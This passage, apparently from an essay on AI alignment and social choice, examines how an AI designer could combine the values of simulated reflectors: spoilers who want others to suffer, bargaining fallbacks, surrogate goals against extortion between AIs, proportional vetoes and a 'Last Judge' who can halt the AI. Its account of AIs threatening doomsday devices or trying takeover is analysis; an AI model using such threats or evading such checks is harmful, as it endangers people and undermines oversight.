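But the spoiler can also use the new fallback. Suppose she values an empty future at 0.5 and the good one at 0. Nothing the 99 are willing to offer would give her as much as 0.5, so she can refuse every deal and leave everyone with an empty future. When the 99 bargained with the same spoiler from the random ballot, the Nash solution gave them a utility of 0.97, so the apparently safer fallback has made them much worse off.

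The fallback works far better against a spoiler who cares only about hell and finds an empty future no better than a good one. The Nash solution gives her about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hell, which a designer might still find unacceptable, and the other 99 have an expected utility of 0.99. The fallback therefore protects the group from a person who wants them to suffer but not from one who would be content if they didn't exist.

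### Setting aside wishes about other people's lives

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed bargaining in two stages. The first stage ignores everybody's wishes about what other participants experience. Each person's utility depends on their own life, the other participants' lives and everything else. Kosoy replaces it with

first-stage utility = the highest utility possible with the same life for oneself and the same "everything else", whatever lives the others have.

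The procedure treats each person as if everyone else's life were going exactly as that person would like. The parties bargain with these adjusted utilities, starting from an outcome in which everyone dies, because Kosoy expects that outcome without a well-designed AI. They then bargain again with their true utilities, using the result of the first stage as the new fallback.

In the first stage, the spoiler no longer has a reason to prefer hell, because the procedure assumes the other 99 are already suffering as much as she wants. If her own life would be equally pleasant either way, she accepts the good future. In the second stage, she prefers hell again, but the 99 now have a fallback of 1 instead of −0.01. They don't need to concede anything, so the good future stays.

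The first stage sets aside kind wishes along with cruel ones, so nobody has to decide which wishes are hostile. This has a drawback for kind people. If one reflector badly wants another to live a better life than that person would choose, she has to bargain for it in the second stage. But most ordinary concern for other participants is still satisfied reasonably well, because those participants bargain for themselves in the first stage.

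Wishes about those who aren't participants, such as animals and newly created minds, are harder to handle. They belong to "everything else", so they count from the beginning. This protects Z's concern for wild places, but if the spoiler wants the AI to create new minds and torment them, that wish counts too. She would have little leverage, since she would die with everyone else if the first stage failed, but the procedure doesn't rule out her wish.

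For extreme cases, Kosoy has considered a stronger adjustment that ignores someone's wishes about "everything else" as well. Someone would have to decide whom to apply it to. A reader pointed out that if it applied to people who seem too willing to let everyone die, it might catch altruists worried about vast future suffering. Kosoy was prepared to accept this for people who really would rather see everyone dead than allow any suffering, and expected there to be few of them. But this would filter out a sincere moral view held by people trying to prevent extreme suffering.

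The boundary between one's own life and other people's can also be unclear. The spoiler might want her experience to include a perfectly detailed copy of somebody else's suffering. If the first stage allows this, the victim's suffering is already in the fallback when the second stage begins. Kosoy hopes that a better theory of which experiences belong to whom could exclude such wishes, but that theory isn't finished.

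### Taking the profit out of bluffing

Some bargaining rules reward people for finding new ways to hurt each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses one, the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value. It assumes that if talks fail, each side would try to maximize its own utility minus the other's. It takes the outcome of that contest as the disagreement point, then divides the gains from cooperating equally between the two sides.

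Under this rule, Alice's button is worth a great deal. If talks fail, she presses it, which leaves her with \$9,500 and Bob with nothing. If they cooperate, they have \$20,000 between them, a gain of \$10,500. Splitting that gain equally gives Alice \$14,750 and Bob \$5,250, so Bob pays her \$4,750 not to press the button, even though she would lose money by pressing it.

Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that more options should never leave a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If she gains a steering wheel, the opponent can expect her to swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves her worse off. Similarly, Bob might pay someone who can't help pressing a button but not Alice, who could choose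 not to press it.

The proposed remedy is a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing. If the parties can coordinate using a shared random signal, this is called a correlated equilibrium. Pressing the button is never best for Alice, whatever Bob does, so both keep their \$10,000 and Bob pays nothing. For the same reason, X gains nothing by threatening to vote for a future it would hate.

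This remedy does nothing against the spoiler. Voting for hell really is her best response if bargaining fails, so the 99 still have a fallback of −0.01. The remedy doesn't filter out anyone's moral concern, but only because it accepts every sincere wish, including hers.

Diffractor says the question is still open. A game can have many correlated equilibria, some fairer than others, and it isn't clear how to choose between them or extend the method to more than two parties. One critic objected that Alice can adopt a policy of pressing the button whenever talks fail, and that this isn't obviously irrational if it makes her richer. The critic also noted that parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback. A bluffer who trains herself to become sincere poses the same danger.

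### Making a failed threat less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs, has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

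A surrogate goal is one example. Bob has an AI negotiate for him and makes it dislike something harmless, such as Alice flying a purple flag, slightly more than it dislikes losing his money. If flying the flag costs Alice \$100, she would rather threaten to do that than threaten to press a button that costs her \$500 and loses Bob \$10,000. The AI is just as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and she carries out her threat, she spends \$400 less and Bob keeps his \$10,000.

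The parties can also agree to renegotiate if their demands clash. In the Center's example, two AIs are deciding what values to give a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They can keep their demands but agree that, if the demands conflict, each will try to take over without using the device. Similarly, X could agree that if the others defy its threat to vote for hell, the group will hold an ordinary random ballot instead, which everyone, including X, prefers.

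These agreements are difficult to set up. A party might demand more because it knows failure will now be less harmful, so the other side will want assurance that the party's demands haven't changed. The parties might also prefer different safe improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. According to the Center, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that each party would choose to take part under certain conditions, but one condition is that the parties can verify how each would have behaved in other circumstances. A designer with access to simulated reflectors could check this more easily than most negotiators.

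A reflector shouldn't adopt a surrogate goal herself, because the AI will act on her values and might treat the purple flag as something she really cares about. It would be safer to give the goal to a simple program that bargains for her.

Surrogate goals don't make extortion unprofitable, even when they work. They are meant to preserve each side's bargaining power, so Bob's AI may still pay Alice \$1,000. They also do little about a sincere spoiler, who wants real suffering, not a flag. If she would be equally happy with a convincing show of suffering that had no victims, and the other 99 valued that show at 0, their fallback would be worth 0.99. But if she knows the difference and cares about it, their fallback is again worth −0.01.

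### Excluding spoilers or their hostile wishes

The most direct solution is to exclude the spoiler. The 99 then have a fallback of 1, and nobody has to give up anything. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested this, but acknowledged that excluding people makes it harder for everyone to agree on an AI's goals and might even lead to war. The reader thought that fanatics are too unpopular for this to matter much.

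The difficulty with 20 reflectors is deciding who counts as a spoiler. If the reflectors vote, X and Y could expel Z by calling its concern for wild places hostile to human beings. The designer could decide before reflection begins, but may then exclude someone who would have changed her mind and keep someone who becomes a spoiler a thousand years later.

A designer could reduce the spoiler's weight instead of removing her. Halving her chance of winning, from 1% to 0.5%, raises the fallback's value to the other 99 from −0.01 to about 0.5. But if she then thinks of a future worth −1,000 to them, that value drops to about −4. No fixed discount is safe unless there is a limit to how bad a future she can ask for.

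Cederborg's own remedy keeps the person in the group but excludes particular wishes. The AI would consider a wish about Steve only if it amounted to concern for his well-being or if he approved of the AI considering it, and the same rule would protect everyone else in the group. The spoiler's wish for hell fails both tests for each of the 99, so the AI ignores it. Even if her remaining wishes led her to choose an empty future, the 99 would have a fallback of 0.99.

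This gives Steve most of the say over which wishes about him are hostile, which seems better than giving it to a majority. But somebody still has to interpret "concern for his well-being", and a fanatic might sincerely believe that torture will save Steve's soul. It can also be unclear whom a wish is about. If Steve wants to torment newly created minds, the AI would ignore a wish to stop him if it classed the wish as hostile to Steve, but count it if it classed the wish as kind to his victims. Cederborg considers giving people this kind of influence over wishes about them necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient, and admits that it will often be hard to tell whether a proposal does so.

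Cederborg has a good example of how sincere concern and hostility can look alike. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animal rights. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff thinks he wants that too, but he mainly wants people to be morally pure. When he learns that many people would go on eating meat even if they knew all the facts, he wants them punished. Nothing Todd could say in a political debate would prove that he isn't like Jeff, so Cederborg thinks it is fair to treat everyone in a debate as if they were like Todd. A designer can't make the same assumption, because the parliament would give one Jeff more power than many Todds.

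The designer could use simulation to distinguish the two men. The designer could tell copies of both that the AI has already guaranteed that no animal will ever suffer again, and ask what else they want done about people who used to eat meat. Todd would have nothing to add, but Jeff would still want them punished. For this to work, the copies would have to believe the guarantee, and the designer would need their consent in advance to deceive them.

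The test would also catch people much less extreme than Jeff. Many thoughtful people believe that a murderer deserves some punishment even if it does no further good, and filtering out every such wish would settle an old moral dispute without argument. Limiting how much harm a wish can do, whatever its motive, would be less intrusive. For instance, the AI could refuse any outcome that a reflector would judge, on reflection, to be worse than an empty future. That allows moderate punishment, rules out hell, and gives the 99 a fallback of at least 0.99. But a reflector who would rather have an empty future than see one wild place cleared could then rule out almost anything, so the limit can't depend on her judgment alone.

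## Vetoes, unanimity and the default of not acting

A reflector who could rule out any future she judged worse than an empty one would hold a veto, the power to stop a decision whatever everyone else wants. Vetoes appeal to people who fear a majority or a large bloc. Under plurality, option a wins although 11 of the 20 reflectors think it worthless. A veto would let any one of those 11 stop a, but it would also let any one reflector stop m.

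A designer can assign veto power in at least four ways. The designer could require unanimity, so that every reflector must accept the whole result. Each reflector could control only the decisions that concern her own life. A bloc could rule out a share of the options close to its share of the members. Or one outsider could approve or reject the finished result.

### What happens after a veto

When somebody vetoes m, a default outcome takes its place, and whoever prefers that default has the most to gain from a veto. The table shows what each bloc gets if all three must accept m and one refuses. It assumes that X would be fairly content with an AI that stays switched off.

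| What follows a refusal | X | Y | Z | Who refuses m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random ballot | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 | Nobody |
| The AI stays off | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | X |
| The AI carries out a | 1 | 0 | 0 | X |
| The AI carries out b | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | Y |
| The AI carries out c | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | Z |

The voting rule and the value of m are the same in every row, so a designer who adopts unanimity without fixing the default has left most of the decision open. The default has to be fixed first, preferably before anyone knows which bloc it favours.

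### Acting only where wishes agree

Coherent extrapolated volition contains a softer kind of veto, because the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leaves other matters alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

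A weak or confused objection counts for little, so this isn't strict unanimity. But Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to counter than to create, and wanted the AI to accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

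Such caution makes sense when a wrong "yes" would be permanent and a wrong "no" could be corrected later. But if people keep clearing wild places while the reflectors disagree, an AI that does nothing allows much of what Z fears, and c may no longer be possible by the time anyone accepts it. Yudkowsky also said that the AI should keep acceptable options open when people's wishes could settle in several different ways. To keep c available, however, the AI would have to stop the clearing, and X could fairly object that it was acting without X's agreement.

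A commenter on Arbital's page raised a general form of the objection. If he became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to be fair, he could share out all resources equally or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either, so inaction needs a defence like any other choice.

It can also be unclear which side is saying "no", since Z opposes clearing the forests and X opposes a ban on clearing them. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that ruling out a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering into a narrow range. This would make it fairly easy to forbid one specific terrible outcome, but in ordinary disputes somebody would have to measure how much of the possible future each side wants to exclude.

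Because a requirement to compromise is hard to remove, Yudkowsky soon suggested that a sufficiently strong win might have to include rewriting the AI's starting rules entirely. He came to see his rules about agreement as ones people might choose to live under later, not necessarily as part of the starting procedure.

### A veto over one's own life

A narrower veto avoids much of this trouble. If each reflector controls only what happens to herself, nobody can block a decision about forests. Cederborg proposes a veto of this kind, under which Steve can block hostile wishes about Steve.

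The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even such modest rights can conflict with what everybody wants. His example involved two people and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works equally well with Ines, Oren and a machine that gives intense pleasure to one user. Oren finds the machine degrading and would like nobody to use it, but he would rather use it himself than see Ines absorbed in it. Ines would enjoy the machine, but she would prefer that Oren use it because she thinks he needs to relax.

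| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren | Nobody uses it | Oren uses it | Ines uses it |
| Ines | Oren uses it | Ines uses it | Nobody uses it |

Whether Oren uses the machine or nobody does is Oren's business, and Oren prefers that nobody does, so the group should rank "nobody" above "Oren". Whether Ines uses it or nobody does is her business, and she prefers to use it, so the group should rank "Ines" above "nobody". Together these rankings put "Ines" above "Oren", yet both of them would rather Oren used it than Ines. Sen proved that any rule that always respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each control one choice of their own will run into such conflicts for some sets of preferences.

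The conflict arises because Ines and Oren each care about how the other lives. If the designer ignores those wishes, Ines uses the machine and Oren stays away, which seems reasonable. Kosoy's two-stage bargaining would start from that result and then let them trade, so Oren could agree to use the machine if Ines stayed out of it. The paradox is less serious if people can give up their rights by agreement. But Oren would have a reason to break the deal, and enforcing it would require somebody to watch him in private.

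A harder problem is deciding which matters belong to each person's own life, and who counts as a person with a veto. Yudkowsky rejected individual control as a starting rule partly because of infants. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to grow into an ordinary adult, so an AI guided only by that mind might turn the child into some kind of super-infant. He also pointed out that a group can later choose to give individuals control, but individuals who already have it can't redesign the rules between them. This is a good reason not to make many personal vetoes permanent at the start. The reflectors would still need a few from the beginning, such as a right to block the others from voting to edit their minds.

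### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that groups of every size should have some power to block. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give his formula. If there are n voters and p options, a coalition of k voters can block

v(k) = ⌈pk/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula subtracts one so that all n voters together can block every option but one, and something is always left.

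A coalition can block an option if all its members prefer every option in some set to it, and they have enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The options that no coalition can block make up the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

Ianovski and Kondratev give the example of 60 people who rank three options in the order a, b, c and 40 who rank them b, c, a. Most voting rules choose a. Under Moulin's rule, each group can block one option, so the 40 block a, the 60 block c, and b is left. Ianovski and Kondratev don't think b is always the better choice. If the options are candidates for president, b would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. But if they are meeting times, most people could probably attend b, while a would leave the hall half empty.

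*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues for using the proportional veto core instead of the Schulze method in work like the Habermas Machine's, because the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. It can choose a statement as common ground even though 40% of the group ranks it last.

With four options and 20 reflectors, the blocs can do the following.

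| Coalition | Members | Vetoes | Option it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | b |
| Y | 7 | 1 | a |
| Z | 4 | 0 | None |
| X and Z | 13 | 2 | b |
| Y and Z | 11 | 2 | a |
| X and Y | 16 | 3 | c |

X and Y can block c because they both prefer m to it and have enough vetoes to remove the other three options, so only m survives. The result is a little fragile, since 15 reflectors would have only two vetoes. If one member of X or Y preferred c to m, c would survive too.

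Ianovski and Kondratev found that about half the options survive on average when every ranking is equally likely and there are many voters but few options. They suggest choosing among the survivors with a rule called veto by consumption. Every voter "eats" their worst option at the same speed and moves to their next worst when it is gone, and the last option left wins. The 20 reflectors would finish a, then b, then c, with most of m still uneaten.

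### What small minorities get

Z can't block anything alone until there are at least six options, and a single reflector can't until there are at least 21. In an older procedure, which Dennis Mueller published in 1978, each of the 20 reflectors would propose one option, making 21 with the status quo. Each reflector in turn would then strike off the remaining option they liked least. Nobody would get their worst outcome, but the order of turns could change the winner.

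With 10,000 possible futures, one reflector could block 499. If 1,000 futures would be terrible for her, she could block just under half of those. A proportional veto therefore protects a small minority from its very worst outcomes but can't guarantee it a tolerable one. The same limit restrains a spoiler, who could block the 499 futures she hated most, even if everyone else liked them, but no others.

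A designer can't just give small groups more veto power. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, cite Moulin's result that a veto in proportion to a group's size is the most a rule can offer without sometimes ruling out every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows how a stronger veto fails with only two voters. One ranks three options a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. Each vetoes the other's favourite. Under the stronger rule they can also veto b together, because each prefers some other option to it, though not the same one, and so no option remains.

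The number of vetoes a bloc gets depends on the number of options, so a bloc can gain by adding options. Suppose X proposes three slightly worse versions of a, bringing the total to seven. X can now block three options, enough to remove b, c and m. Y and Z together can also block three, but there are now four versions of a, so the original wins. Before counting vetoes, the designer could delete any option that everyone ranks below another, but X could get round this by making each version slightly better for somebody. A stronger remedy is to let similar options share one weight. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a general form of the veto core, due to Kizilkaya and Kempe, that allows unequal weights for options. If all the versions of a together count as one option, m wins again, though someone has to judge which options are similar.

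The rule also ignores how much people dislike an option. Before anyone thinks of m, X blocks b and Y blocks a, so only c is left. Z, the smallest bloc, gets its favourite, while X gets 0.2 and Y gets 0.3, less than either would expect from a random ballot. Dong and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which almost all voters approved almost all the options but the proportional veto core chose one that nobody approved. In their version, people can't help block an option they approve. They also consider requiring a minimum share of approvals. If half the reflectors had to approve the result, c would probably fail too, so nothing would pass and the default would apply.

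### Majority rule with a veto

Unanimity loses information because people can't express a doubt without blocking the proposal, as Mara found when she had evidence against a plan. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose giving every voter three choices: for, against and veto. A proposal passes if more people vote for it than against it and nobody vetoes it. Anyone can still stop a proposal, but a person with mild evidence against it can say so without stopping it. Bouton and his colleagues show that, in a broad class of situations, such rules are better for everyone than the usual forms of unanimity.

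With three choices, Mara and her two colleagues could each vote according to their own findings and keep their vetoes in reserve. They would then decide wrongly 22% of the time without talking, the same as if they had pooled their findings. Under unanimity, the rate would be 32%.

The same three economists tested the idea at the University of Bonn and reported the results in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). A computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar, and each member of a group of nine saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted, without discussion, on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group's decision was right. Red was the default, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it.

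In one version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour, so a red ball was weak evidence. In the other, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 70 blue and 30 red. A single red ball then made the red jar the better guess, even if the other eight people had seen blue. The table shows how often groups were wrong in the second half of the sessions.

| Rule | A red ball is weak evidence | A red ball settles the question |
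|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

When red balls were weak evidence, nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to choose blue when blue was right. People who had seen a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, twice as often as the theory predicted. With the third choice available, 94.5% of them voted for red and 2.3% used the veto.

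When one red ball settled the question, ordinary majority rule did much worse than the other rules, because eight people with blue balls could outvote the one with the red ball. (The small difference between unanimity and majority rule with a veto could be chance.) Oren is in that person's position if he alone has read what happens to the wild places after a century. A veto lets him stop a mistaken majority even if he can't convince it in time.

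The labels on the ballot may also affect the decision. Under a logically equivalent rule called constructive abstention, people with mild doubts abstain, and a vote against the proposal is a veto. Bouton and colleagues predicted that people who simply vote for the colour they have seen would block good proposals too often under this rule.

This is good evidence for adding a third choice whenever a group requires unanimity. But the participants all wanted the same thing, unlike the 20 reflectors. A bloc that prefers the default to m can veto m under either rule.

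### Holding out for concessions

A bloc may also threaten to veto a result it likes in order to get a better one. Suppose every bloc must consent to the result, and a refusal leads to a random ballot. Z prefers m to the ballot, but says it will refuse unless the deal gives c a 40% chance. X would then get 0.50 and Y 0.54, still better than the ballot's 0.49 and 0.41, so both have a reason to give in. If they do, Z's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Economists call this hold-up. Z can exploit the others' need for its consent, but it isn't a spoiler, because it doesn't want them to suffer.

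X can do the same. If X demands a 30% chance of a while Z demands its 40% chance of c, Y is left with 0.33. Y would do better with the ballot, so the deal fails and everyone is worse off than with m.

Individual vetoes make such failures more likely. If each of the 20 reflectors has an independent 5% chance of pushing a demand too far, a deal that needs all of them fails 64% of the time. A deal that needs only 17 fails less than 2% of the time, and the four members of Z can still block it together. Requiring 17 votes therefore still protects Z and prevents a lone holdout from blocking a deal, but it also prevents a lone reflector with a serious complaint from blocking one. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that requiring more votes reduces the risk of a harmful decision but makes agreement harder to reach. *An experimental investigation of the calculus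 of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment based on their model, in which groups could choose their own voting rules.

A whole bloc can still hold out, so the designer also has to make refusal less profitable. One way is to rule out further offers after a veto. If Z's refusal leads straight to the ballot, Z gets 0.34 instead of 0.5 and gains nothing by refusing. The reflectors would find this rule hard to enforce, since they would all want to reopen talks once Z had refused. A designer who controls the setting could enforce it, with an exception for a veto that is based on a newly discovered fact.

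Each reflector could also have a limited budget for vetoes. Dong and colleagues show that their version of the veto core is the equilibrium of a game in which each voter has a budget for blocking options. If Z spends its whole budget blocking m, it can't also block a. The designer could also check whether Z really prefers the default, using the methods that would expose X if it understated the value of m. The group would have to agree beforehand to disregard a veto that failed this check. Otherwise, the designer could use a doubtful reading to silence a sincere objection.

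The choice of default also affects hold-up. If a refusal leaves the AI off, as in the second row of the earlier table, X can hold out for almost an 80% chance of a, because Y and Z would accept even that to avoid an outcome worth only 0.10 to them. A good default is neither comfortable nor unbearable for any bloc. The random ballot comes fairly close to this if the group has no spoilers.

### One outside judge

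The reflectors could all accept a result that would horrify anyone outside the group. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the result before the AI acted on it and give a single answer, yes or no. This judge would have much less influence than one who could edit the result.

But he also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He thought any good future would contain something that horrifies people today. Arbital describes a similar worry about ancient Greeks who look at the future and find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, they may never discover that a fault in their design is about to turn the world into paperclips. The judge should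 therefore try to catch disasters, not decide whether the result is pleasing, though it may be hard to tell a disaster from a moral advance.

A judge's refusal may also tempt the designers to find out what was wrong and change the result to suit themselves. Arbital suggests letting out only the judge's yes or no, for example by putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. Looking at the simulated future could itself be dangerous if it contains something that can take over the viewer's mind.

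In another of Arbital's proposals, the combined extrapolated will of everyone who contributed to building the AI votes yes or no on what all of humanity would want. If the vote is no, the AI works out a second result that leaves out the parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they had the power. If the vote on that result is also no, the AI shuts down safely.

This proposal guards against hold-up. The AI ignores any thoughts the contributors have about whether refusing would get them something better, so they can judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. It also ignores humanity's worries about this check, so the threat of a refusal doesn't change what humanity asks for. A designer could try something similar with an outside judge by not telling the judge what would follow a refusal.

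The number of refusals needs a limit. If the reflectors had to bring a new option each time, a judge who favoured c could refuse m, b and a until only c was left. Arbital gives another reason to stop early: after a dozen attempts, the result that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. Its procedure allows two refusals before the AI shuts down, and a shutdown suits X in the example of the 20 reflectors.
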